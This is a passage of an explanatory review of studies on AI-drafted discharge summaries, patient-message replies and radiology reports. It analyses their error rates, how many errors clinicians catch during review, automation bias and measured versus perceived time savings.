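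The physicians who used the drafts also reported the errors, so the figures leave out every error they missed. The share of drafts with a reported inaccuracy is roughly the true share multiplied by the chance that the physician noticed. If physicians noticed half of the drafts with an inaccuracy, the true share is 40% rather than 20%. If they noticed only as often as physicians in the children's emergency trial noticed wrong abbreviations, it is about 74%. The harm ratings have the same problem, because a physician who doesn't notice that a draft omits a follow-up scan will rate the draft harmless. TechTarget quotes the published article's statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review," but physicians could report only the omissions they had identified.

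The reported 20% inaccuracy rate may also be too low because most of the feedback was on drafts that physicians used. They commented on 40% of those drafts but only 7% of the ones they didn't use, so 88 of the 100 drafts with feedback had been used. Unused drafts made up 43% of all drafts. In a hypothetical split where 14 of the 88 used drafts and 6 of the 12 unused ones had an inaccuracy, the rate would match the reported 20%, but weighting unused drafts by their actual share would raise it to about 31%. However, physicians may have ignored drafts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having already written the summary.

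Asking the treating physician has an advantage, because they know which details matter. An outside reviewer working from the notes may count an omission as an error when the patient's own doctor would have left the detail out deliberately. But the Stanford numbers are best read as counts of the errors that busy physicians noticed and reported. No physician reported potential for severe harm, but with only 100 drafts, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, even if the physicians noticed everything.

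The drafts saved little time, as measured by computer logs. The median time physicians spent in the discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven physicians had earlier data for comparison. Five of them became faster, and two became slower by up to 1.5 minutes. Nearly a third of the physicians thought they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the typical logged time before the drafts. Stanford's researchers think this is because correcting a draft feels easier than writing one. The logs may also have missed some of the work. Liang estimates that a summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, so physicians may do much of the work while reading other parts of the chart, and the drafts could have saved time there.

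Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale. Only ten physicians answered both surveys, two of them had worse scores, and there was no comparison group, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The hospital kept the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its record system's supplier.

### Whether another doctor would sign the summary

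Another approach is to ask independent doctors whether a summary is fit to use. Researchers at Imperial College London did this for 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries for half of the stays from the patient record, and clinicians had written the other half at the time. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which were AI-written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate, more complete and less likely to contain a potentially harmful error.

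The two halves covered different patients, so the comparison depends on how similar the groups were. With about 650 stays in each, a 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance if the split was random. The 70% figure means that doctors would have refused to sign three in ten of the original summaries from real care without more than minor changes. Either many real summaries are poor or doctors judge each other's work harshly.

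The 92% figure includes summaries that needed a change, though, so it doesn't measure how many could be used unedited. Goldsmith's article describes an earlier, much smaller test of GPT-4 by the same Imperial group. Doctors would have signed eight of the nine test summaries, but only three without changes. The other five needed minor changes. In a discharge summary, a minor change can be a single digit in a dose. Imperial says that some of its AI summaries contained incorrect information and that clinicians can't accept them without review.

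The earlier test also shows how much an approval rate can depend on the answers doctors can choose from. In the first round of development, they could answer only yes or no, and they refused 47% of the summaries. After the team improved its instructions to the model and added the answer "yes, with minor changes," refusals fell to 18%. But plain yes answers rose only from 53% to 54%, so the new option could account for most of the apparent improvement.

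A Dutch study of a larger model had less favorable results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o tool built into the record system at the University Medical Centre Groningen. It compared 292 unedited drafts with the physicians' summaries for the same patients, across 16 departments. Two clinicians scored each pair without knowing who wrote which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the drafts and the physicians' summaries. However, both clinicians said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine clinical use, compared with 85.3% of the drafts. Both rejected nine of the drafts and none of the physicians' summaries.

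Twenty of the drafts had large gaps and scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Of these, ten lacked the clinical course, which a discharge summary is mainly meant to convey, and nine lacked the management plan. The tool produced no text for six other patients.

The clinicians in Groningen reported no fabrications in the 292 drafts, although they had instructions to look for them. At the San Francisco rate, there would have been about 67. GPT-4o may well be better than GPT-4 Turbo, but the clinicians did not have the patient's record and could easily have missed a plausible fabrication. Mehri and colleagues defend this as realistic because family doctors also read summaries without the record. For the same reason, a plausible fabrication that hospital clinicians miss will probably get past the family doctor too.

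Groningen then gave the tool to 21 residents and four physician assistants, who had to review and edit its drafts. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) counted 379 drafts over nine weeks. Users copied text from the tool in 58.5% of admissions, close to the 57% at Stanford, but the researchers could identify AI text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Some users must have heavily rewritten or dropped the text they copied, perhaps because they checked it carefully or just disliked the style. Most users (86.9%) said that the drafts reduced their documentation time, but the hospital could not measure the time accurately, and the Stanford results are a reason not to rely on users' impressions.

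EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reported in 2026 that NHS England had introduced a similar tool at two London hospital trusts, including Chelsea and Westminster. Two months before the public demonstration that April, senior doctors had warned that the Chelsea and Westminster pilot could lose clinically relevant information (*AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn*, 2026). The findings from San Francisco and Groningen support their concern about omissions.

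### Fabrications that survived editing

Researchers at New York University measured the errors left after clinicians edited drafts under time pressure, which none of the comparisons above did. Their study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) had ten minutes to read each patient's chart, then three minutes to improve each of two hospital courses, one written by the AI and one by the patient's clinicians. They were not told which was which.

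The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. These percentages are based on the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version, adjusted for length. The edits also changed the meaning of the AI's drafts less, by 2.4% compared with 4.9% on an automated measure. Small and colleagues took this to mean that the AI had produced better drafts.

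Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, with two reviewing each pair. They found the AI-based versions more complete and about equal overall. But they judged the clinician-based version freer of fabrications and other errors in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-based version freer in 19, and saw no difference in 129. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52, and the hospitalists attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

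The AI text needed less editing by one measure, but more errors remained in it than in the other version after residents had three minutes to edit each. Automation bias is one possible explanation. Lead author William Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. Alternatively, the AI drafts may have had more errors to begin with. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the share of errors that residents caught cannot be calculated.

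The setting also made errors hard to catch. In their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (2025), Subramanian and Rosner point out that the residents were reviewing unfamiliar patients and had only ten minutes with each chart. Unlike a resident who had looked after the patient all week, one who took over that morning might not know that the surgery came before the fever. This is common in hospitals with frequent shift changes.

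Many of the timing errors arose because the tool condensed the chart in several steps, each of which could lose a date. The models of 2023 could not process a whole chart at once, so the tool summarized each longer note, combined the results into daily summaries, listed what had changed each day, and wrote the draft mostly from those lists. If "continue antibiotics, started Tuesday" in a Thursday note was shortened to "antibiotics" in the daily summary, the final draft might have the treatment starting on Thursday. Newer models can process far more text at once, which Small and colleagues say makes the intermediate summaries unnecessary.

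The hospital's tool now links each fact in a draft to the note it came from. This should make fabrications and inaccuracies much quicker to check, but it doesn't help find omissions.

### The 12% rate at Mount Sinai

The most alarming result comes from an evaluation at Mount Sinai in New York, in which software flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 AI-written summaries as hallucinations. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes the evaluation, which was posted as a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026. The researchers built the software to break each summary into small factual statements and check them one by one. The tool they evaluated, Epic IP Insights, is part of the record system and appears to write summaries for staff to read during a stay, so it is similar to a discharge summary tool but not the same.

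That works out to about 60 statements per summary, seven of them flagged. If the flagged statements were spread evenly, almost every summary would have some. The summary is meant to save reading the chart, but a clinician who wanted to correct everything would have to find seven problems among 60 statements each time.

Before the main analysis, the researchers compared the software's results with physicians' judgments on 295 statements, and the two matched on 96.95%. That is good agreement, but the statements came from only five summaries. A 3% disagreement is also large relative to a hallucination rate of 12%. The true rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or nearer 15% if every one was a missed hallucination. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but some may have been inaccuracies, which checking software can also flag.

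The evaluation found that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. This may omit less information than the figure suggests, because hospital notes repeat each other a great deal and the Imperial group deliberately removed many nursing notes and other entries that its doctors considered less useful. But the summary can't include a finding that appears only in a note the tool didn't use, and a clinician can't tell from the summary which notes were left out.

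The researchers also had the tool summarize the same material again, and the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A second draft for the same patient may therefore contain errors that the first did not. This is a problem for anyone hoping to approve a tool once and then stop checking, and a reason to test a tool on several drafts per patient. The Groningen researchers generated each summary only once, with settings meant to keep the output as stable as possible.

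Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification, which is a large share given the flagged rate of 12%.

### Why the published rates cannot be compared

Depending on which study one reads, AI summaries contain fabrications 12% of the time, 2% of the time or never:

| Study | Model or tool | Who looked for fabrications | Access to the record | Result |
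|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo | Two hospitalists per summary | All the notes | 0.23 per summary |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The physician receiving the draft | Yes, and knew the patient | In 2% of summaries |
| Groningen | GPT-4o | Two clinicians per summary | None | In 0 of 292 summaries |
| Mount Sinai | Epic IP Insights | Software | Yes | 11.79% of statements |

New York and Imperial are missing from the table because they published comparisons and ratings rather than counts of fabrications.

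The error figures use different units, and converting them to the same unit widens the gap. Mount Sinai's seven flagged statements per summary are about 30 times San Francisco's 0.23. Stanford counted summaries with at least one fabrication, and by that measure Mount Sinai's figure would probably be close to 100%, a larger difference than the roughly sixfold one between their headline percentages.

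Much of this gap could come from differences in what the studies counted as errors. San Francisco's reviewers counted inaccuracies separately from fabrications. Combining the two gives 1.16 errors per summary, five times the figure for fabrications alone, and Mount Sinai's rate is then about six times San Francisco's instead of 30. Definitions also had a large effect in the San Francisco emergency study. Williams and colleagues counted 11 cases of invented follow-up appointments or referrals and 7 of invented advice on when to return, in addition to cases where GPT-4 filled in blanked-out text, a problem that would hardly ever arise in a working hospital. The Seoul study excluded standard advice from its count.

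Who does the checking may matter even more. Software can check all 60 statements in a summary and do the same for the next 670 summaries, while a physician with patients waiting checks the statements that look odd. Groningen's clinicians had nothing to check the summaries against. The search for unsupported statements becomes more thorough from Groningen to Stanford to San Francisco to Mount Sinai, and the number found rises in the same order. Four studies of different tools can't prove that thoroughness is the reason, but it would be rash to conclude from these figures that Groningen has the safest tool.

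Omission rates also depend on how long the drafts are. In all four comparisons, the longer or less concise text was also more complete. In New York, the AI drafts averaged 282 words and the clinicians' versions 226, and the hospitalists found the edited AI versions more complete. In Groningen, the AI drafts averaged 124 words and the clinicians' versions 204, and the clinicians found the drafts less complete. San Francisco's drafts were more concise and less complete than the physicians' summaries, while Seoul's emergency drafts were less concise and more complete than the physicians' notes. Completeness therefore depends partly on the length a hospital requests. A hospital worried about omissions can ask for longer drafts, but these give the clinician more text to check and contain more statements that could be wrong.

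The studies also used different models, and all those named are now more than a year old. Paired reviewers working through the notes found 0.23 fabrications per summary with GPT-4 Turbo, while users giving voluntary feedback reported fabrications in 2% of summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that fall is surely progress, but nobody can say how much because the errors were counted in different ways.

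Comparisons with clinicians' own summaries are more reliable, since each study judged both by the same rules. Their results still differ, as Imperial's doctors preferred the AI summaries and Groningen's trusted the physicians' more. The standard of the human summaries may explain part of this. At Imperial, doctors would have approved 70% of them with at most minor changes, whereas in Groningen both clinicians trusted 95.5%. Groningen's sample may have been unusually good, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left that week had a finished letter the researchers could use, and the hospital could not compare them with the rest. A draft that improves on clinicians' summaries in one hospital could be worse than those in another, so each hospital needs to measure the errors in its own clinicians' summaries before it can say what an unedited draft would add.

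## Replies to patients: an experiment with errors planted in the drafts

None of the discharge summary studies could measure what share of errors clinicians caught, because nobody knew beforehand where the errors were. The direct way to measure this is to give clinicians drafts with known errors and count how many errors remain after review. Replies to patients' online messages suit this method well because they are only a few sentences long and a physician can review a batch in one sitting.

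Clinicians also tend to review these drafts in a hurry. Most US health systems let patients message their doctors through a patient portal, which is a website or app. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that the number of messages rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* cites research in which clinicians spent 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, with 37% of this activity outside working hours. Some laws that make clinics disclose their use of AI exempt replies that a clinician has reviewed, and a quick glance may count as review.

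A discharge summary mostly reports what is already in the chart, but a reply to a patient often gives new advice, such as whether a symptom can wait until Monday. A drafted reply can therefore accurately reflect the chart and still be dangerous because the model failed to recognize an emergency.

### The four errors

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

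- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, when the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. It can kill a child who doesn't get to a hospital quickly. It often starts with vomiting and stomach pain, so the draft would have sounded reasonable. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the error.

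Physicians caught the other errors only slightly more often. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to fix each one. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error, but that is almost certain to happen at that rate. If a physician has a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all four is about 1 in 81.

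The error in the ketoacidosis reply was an omission, but it should have been easier to catch than a follow-up scan missing from a discharge summary, because the evidence was in the patient's message and not somewhere in a long chart. The physician still had to think about the message as if there were no draft, which is harder when a plausible answer is already on the screen.

For each of the four errors, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited something else in the draft and left the error in. Physicians in the children's emergency trial also edited other parts of drafts and left wrong abbreviations in.

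Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest automation bias and complacency as explanations, and add that a physician who has been shown a likely diagnosis finds it harder to think of a less likely one. They propose that software highlight critical text such as medication names. This could help with the misspelled drug, but not with a diagnosis missing from the draft.

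PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 95% of the physicians surveyed found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 70% found them accurate. Eighty percent said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% (15 physicians) considered them safe to use. Only one physician in the study had sent no errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent at least one.

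A physician who notices no errors will understandably think all 18 drafts were good, so a hospital can't use its clinicians' satisfaction as evidence of safety.

### How far this applies to a real inbox

The miss rate is high even allowing for the small sample of 20 physicians. For an error that 13 of them missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 85%. The small number of errors is a bigger limitation, because four can't represent everything a model gets wrong. These four also range from a spelling mistake to a potentially fatal delay. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelled name but left it because they thought the patient would understand it.

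The experiment also had no group writing replies from scratch. Some of the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis might have blamed a stomach bug without an AI draft, and some may have already believed the outdated vaccination advice. Participants in the studies that Goddard pooled often made errors without computer output too. The simulation is therefore good evidence that review is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how much worse the drafts made the replies.

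The artificial setting could have made the physicians less careful or more careful than they would be in practice. They had never met these patients, and their mistakes would harm nobody. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, and if errors are much rarer in a real inbox, physicians will probably be less alert to them.

Clinicians in early live trials were also far less willing to use the drafts. Hu and colleagues summarize a study by Majid Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of GPT-4's drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. Unedited sending was many times more common in the simulation. The low use in live trials does not reassure me much, because clinicians ignored many of the early drafts for being irrelevant or badly worded, and will presumably use more as the drafts improve.

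### Drafts that physicians would send unedited

In an earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked physicians whether the drafts needed editing at all. They had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question for their doctor. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's replies without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

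Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind the study, reports that the physicians judged 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% fit to send unedited. Left unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could pose a risk of death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to get medical care urgently.

There were only 100 drafts, so 0.6% can't be a share of the drafts, and the four figures must be percentages of the physicians' ratings. They all fit a total of 156 ratings. If that is the total, the 0.6% for risk of death was one physician's rating of one draft, and the 7.1% was only 11 ratings.

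The physicians considered about 42% of these drafts unfit to send unedited but only 7.1% risky, so most of the edits needed had little to do with safety. The risky drafts resemble the blood clot and ketoacidosis replies in Biro's simulation. If physicians caught a third of them, as they did in that simulation, the share of risky replies would fall from 7.1% to 4.7%, or about 1 in 21. This is only an illustration, because GPT-4 is long out of date and cancer patients' questions are more likely than most to involve an emergency.

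The edited replies were closer to GPT-4's drafts in length and content than to the replies the physicians had written themselves. The physicians often kept the educational material that GPT-4 had added. This could be an improvement, because a busy doctor might have left out a useful explanation. But GPT-4's drafts were less direct about what the patient should do. Physicians may "adopt the assessment by the LLM" rather than use the LLM to phrase their own, according to a passage from the study quoted in MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*.

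Emergency physicians in Seoul also stayed close to the drafts, but those drafts described care that had already happened. When a doctor stays close to a drafted reply, the model's advice can determine what the patient does next. Trust in machines may only partly explain why the oncologists kept so much of the drafts. They thought that a human had written the draft in 31% of cases, so they may have been reluctant to rewrite a decent reply.

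Newer models write more replies that clinicians would leave unedited. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, tested three systems on 51 real messages to the Mayo Clinic, chosen because they required clinical judgment. Six clinicians with access to the patients' records rated the drafts without knowing which system had written them. They thought that about 28% of the drafts from Epic, which supplies the record system, needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the drafts from two in-house systems. The in-house systems used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gathered information from the patient's records before drafting.

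Even the better systems made clinical errors. One Gemini draft mentioned a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart. Another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer, though the test requires no fasting. All three systems advised one patient to repeat the PSA test every six months, which was wrong for his situation. A hospital that compared the drafts instead of having a clinician review them would have missed this error, because all three gave the same advice.

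Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so they report no error rate. The clinicians agreed much less about correctness than about empathy (0.25 versus 0.61, where 1 is complete agreement). A draft that one clinician would send unedited could therefore contain something a colleague would consider wrong.

### Writing, editing and instructing

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had written them.

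| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time if changed | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average time if unchanged (calculated) | – | 21 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing cut the average time almost in half, but nearly all of the saving came from the 110 drafts that the doctors did not change. When they changed a draft, it took them about as long as writing an answer from scratch.

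Instructing the model was slower. Doctors needed an average of 2.6 instructions for each draft they changed, and two drafts needed seven. At these speeds, instructing the model takes longer than writing replies from scratch if more than about 45% of the drafts need changes. The true threshold may be higher, because the drafts that needed changes may have been for harder questions, which would also take longer to answer from scratch.

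Raters found the doctors' own answers less accurate and less complete than the directly edited drafts, and rated twice as many of them harmful. The doctors' own answers were also shorter, averaging 90 characters compared with 335. For routine questions like these, a draft that a doctor has read and mostly left alone seems safer than a hurried answer.

However, Sharma and colleagues did not report how many of the seven harmful answers in the editing group were unchanged drafts, so it is unclear how much the editing helped. The questions were also general, with fairly standard answers, and did not require the model to assess an individual patient's symptoms. The most dangerous drafts in Biro's simulation misjudged those symptoms.

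Some drafts needed correcting. One said that surgeons don't put a needle into the eye during cataract surgery, although they use needles for some steps. Another told patients to eat nothing for six hours beforehand, although this surgery normally uses local anesthetic and two hours is enough. But corrections made up only 27 of the 142 changes the researchers counted. Deleting unnecessary detail was more than twice as common.

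The doctors also knowingly left in advice they would not have given themselves. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong." If many doctors do the same, the model's default becomes the hospital's advice without anyone deciding that it should.

Editing introduced some mistakes too. Nine of the directly edited answers contained informal phrasing or errors in grammar or punctuation. The model misapplied five instructions, in one case deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third. The software highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

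### When correcting a draft takes longer than writing

Clinicians using drafts in real inboxes have saved little time, if any. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians at the University of California San Diego spent longer reading and sent longer replies when drafts were available, while the time they took to reply did not change. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covers 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used an average of 20% of the drafts. Their reading and writing times did not change, but their scores for workload and exhaustion improved.

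AI tools seem less likely to save clinicians time on replies than on other documentation. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies of AI tools in which clinicians reviewed and edited the output. Documentation time fell in all but one, a study of inbox replies.

One reason is that replies are short, so a draft can save little writing time. In a sample of real replies from Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in New Hampshire, clinicians wrote an average of 55 words, which takes a minute or two to type. Most of the remaining work is understanding the problem and checking the chart, which a careful clinician has to do with or without a draft.

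Another reason is that the software drafts replies that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 clinicians at a New York health system, where 80% of the messages with drafts received no reply. Clinicians used 19.4% of drafts overall. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing them may offset the saving.

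Suppose 100 messages arrive, and a clinician answers 20 of them and uses the draft for four. If each draft used saves 20 seconds, the total saving is 80 seconds. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would take 96 seconds, which is more than the drafts saved.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth tried to estimate how much editing drafts would need. They collected 146,000 primary care conversations, but used nearly all of them to train models and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician could keep, would have to delete and would have to add.

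The score combines two shares: precision, which is how much of the draft the clinician could keep, and recall, which is how much of the clinician's reply was already in the draft:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two sentences match. Precision is 20%, recall is 50%, and the score is 29%. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and write two.

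Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the reduction in editing. The best models scored 25% to 26%, but one clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored only 24%. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects differences in judgment and style that also exist between competent clinicians. The score also gives deletions the same weight as additions, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

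In practice, clinicians probably edit much less than this, because they accept replies they would not have written. The ophthalmologists left 76% of the drafts unchanged when they could edit them directly. The Dartmouth score is better understood as a measure of the work needed to turn a draft into the clinician's own reply. Clinicians who skip that work save time, but the model's judgment replaces some of their own in the reply the patient gets.

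Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that editing may take longer than writing, but the study did not measure time. Co-author Tim Burdick, a family doctor, thinks this could happen when a clinician has to change 75% of a draft, and guesses that drafts won't save much effort until that share falls below 30%. Physicians he works with say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. These are all impressions, and impressions proved unreliable in the Stanford discharge summary trial.

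The drafts that take the most work to correct may be those that answer a question too soon. In the Dartmouth data, 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of replies from models without special prompts or training. Medical assessments appeared in 34% of clinicians' replies and 89% of those models' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question asking whether she could be pregnant. The draft saved the physician no writing, and if the physician had edited only the wording, the patient would have received advice about her diet instead.

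## Draft radiology reports: speed, accuracy and how often drafts are accepted unchanged

When a model drafts a radiology report from an image, the radiologist has to check the draft against that image. To check the words "no pneumothorax," for example, the radiologist has to follow the edge of both lungs on the X-ray, as they would have done without a draft. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. By contrast, a clinician who doubts a dose in a discharge summary can search the chart for the drug's name. The physicians in Biro's simulation who missed the ketoacidosis also had the evidence in a few lines of text.

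### How a model turns an image into a report

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, trained on its own X-rays. The software crops out the black borders and puts the new images in the right half of a square, with an earlier X-ray of the patient in the left half for comparison. An image encoder divides the square into 4,096 patches and converts their content into numbers. A language model then writes the report from these numbers and a short prompt that gives the type of X-ray, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. The name presumably helps the model match the radiologist's phrasing. The draft is ready in about three seconds. The language model has 125 million parameters, compared with 8 billion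 for the one that drafts emergency notes in Seoul.

Radiologists often compare a new image with earlier ones in their reports, using phrases such as "unchanged since March." A model trained on these reports can produce such comparisons even when no earlier X-ray exists. In an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong gives this as an example of hallucination. Hong estimates from several studies that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain a hallucination or an unsupported statement. A radiologist can catch a false mention of an earlier X-ray fairly easily by checking whether there was one, but a missed nodule is harder to catch because the draft will describe the lungs as clear.

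If radiologists look at the image as carefully as before, a draft saves them only the time they would have spent dictating and typing. If they save more time than that, they spent less time looking at the image. This isn't always bad, since a draft may direct them to a fracture they would have taken longer to find.

Radiologists also make mistakes and disagree with one another. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on evaluating software that reviews CT reports, puts the discrepancy rate at about 3% to 5% for routine radiology reports and higher for emergency scans. A draft that differs from the radiologist's opinion may therefore be right.

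### Live use at Northwestern

From November 2023 to April 2024, some of Northwestern's radiologists could choose the AI draft as a template in their usual reporting software. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported from a draft with 11,980 they had reported shortly before they began using the tool. About four in five were chest X-rays. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the tool showed no clear change in speed.

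The researchers estimated a total saving of just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds per X-ray rather than 29. The 29 seconds comes from a statistical model that doesn't weight every X-ray equally, so 19 may be closer to what the hospitals gained. Both figures are far below the radiologists' own impression. In *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, Freeman (2025) quotes Samir Abboud, a radiologist and one of the researchers, as saying that the tool "doubled our efficiency." Some radiologists may have saved much more time than average, but they may also have overestimated the saving, as the Stanford physicians did with their discharge summary drafts.

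To check accuracy, radiologists rated 800 of the finished reports, half of them from before the tool was available. The raters didn't know which reports had started as drafts and never rated their own. On a four-point scale, the lower scores meant the rater disagreed with a critical finding, one that would change the patient's immediate care. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

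This comparison would have revealed a large drop in quality, but it could easily have missed a rise in serious errors. If 3% of reports written without a draft contained a serious error and drafts doubled that to 6%, a simple comparison of 400 reports of each kind would detect the increase only about half the time. The raters also agreed on a report's score in only 61% of cases.

Peer review can also miss errors because the rater sees the same kind of image as the radiologist who signed the report and can overlook the same faint nodule. Finding out whether the nodule was there would take a CT scan or months of follow-up.

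Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the notes radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it. There were 16 in the 11,980 reports from before the tool was introduced and 17 in the 11,980 written with it. The similar counts offer little reassurance because addenda almost certainly miss most errors. At a discrepancy rate of 3%, about 360 of the earlier reports would have had one, and the 16 addenda would account for fewer than one in 20 of those.

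The two sets of X-rays came from different patients, and radiologists may have chosen the draft template for simpler cases. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study of another model, avoided this problem by having one junior radiologist edit an AI draft while another wrote a report on the same X-ray from scratch. The reports that began as drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and agreement (4.30 against 4.14). A senior radiologist then revised and finalized the reports before they reached the patient's doctor. The study is good evidence that drafts help less experienced radiologists when a second person checks their work.

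### Pneumothorax alerts as a test of unedited drafts

Neither study compared edited drafts with unedited ones, but a side experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some idea of what would happen without editing. From February to April 2024, software searched the text of 97,651 drafts for unexpected pneumothorax needing urgent attention. No clinician saw the alerts, so the results depended on the drafts alone.

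The software raised 78 alerts, about one a day. The radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them, and the other 22 were false alarms. The researchers later reviewed the final reports and found 33 cases that should have triggered an alert. The software had missed nine of these, or 27% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 46%). In eight of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, but the draft stated there was no significant pneumothorax. If someone had signed those drafts unedited, the patients' doctors would have had no reason to look again.

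Nine misses in 97,651 drafts is about one in 10,900. A hospital could check thousands of drafts without finding a miss, even though the model missed more than a quarter of the pneumothorax cases that mattered. The count covers only pneumothorax, one of many dangerous findings on an X-ray, and leaves out any cases the radiologist also missed.

An alert from the software was available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The software also identified a pneumothorax in two patients whose clinicians recognized it only hours later. One went home from the emergency department because a preliminary reading had missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The other was in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the team noticed the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level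 fell 11 hours after the X-ray. Showing such alerts to clinicians could clearly help patients, but it is a different use of the drafts from signing them unedited.

### How often radiologists accept a draft unchanged

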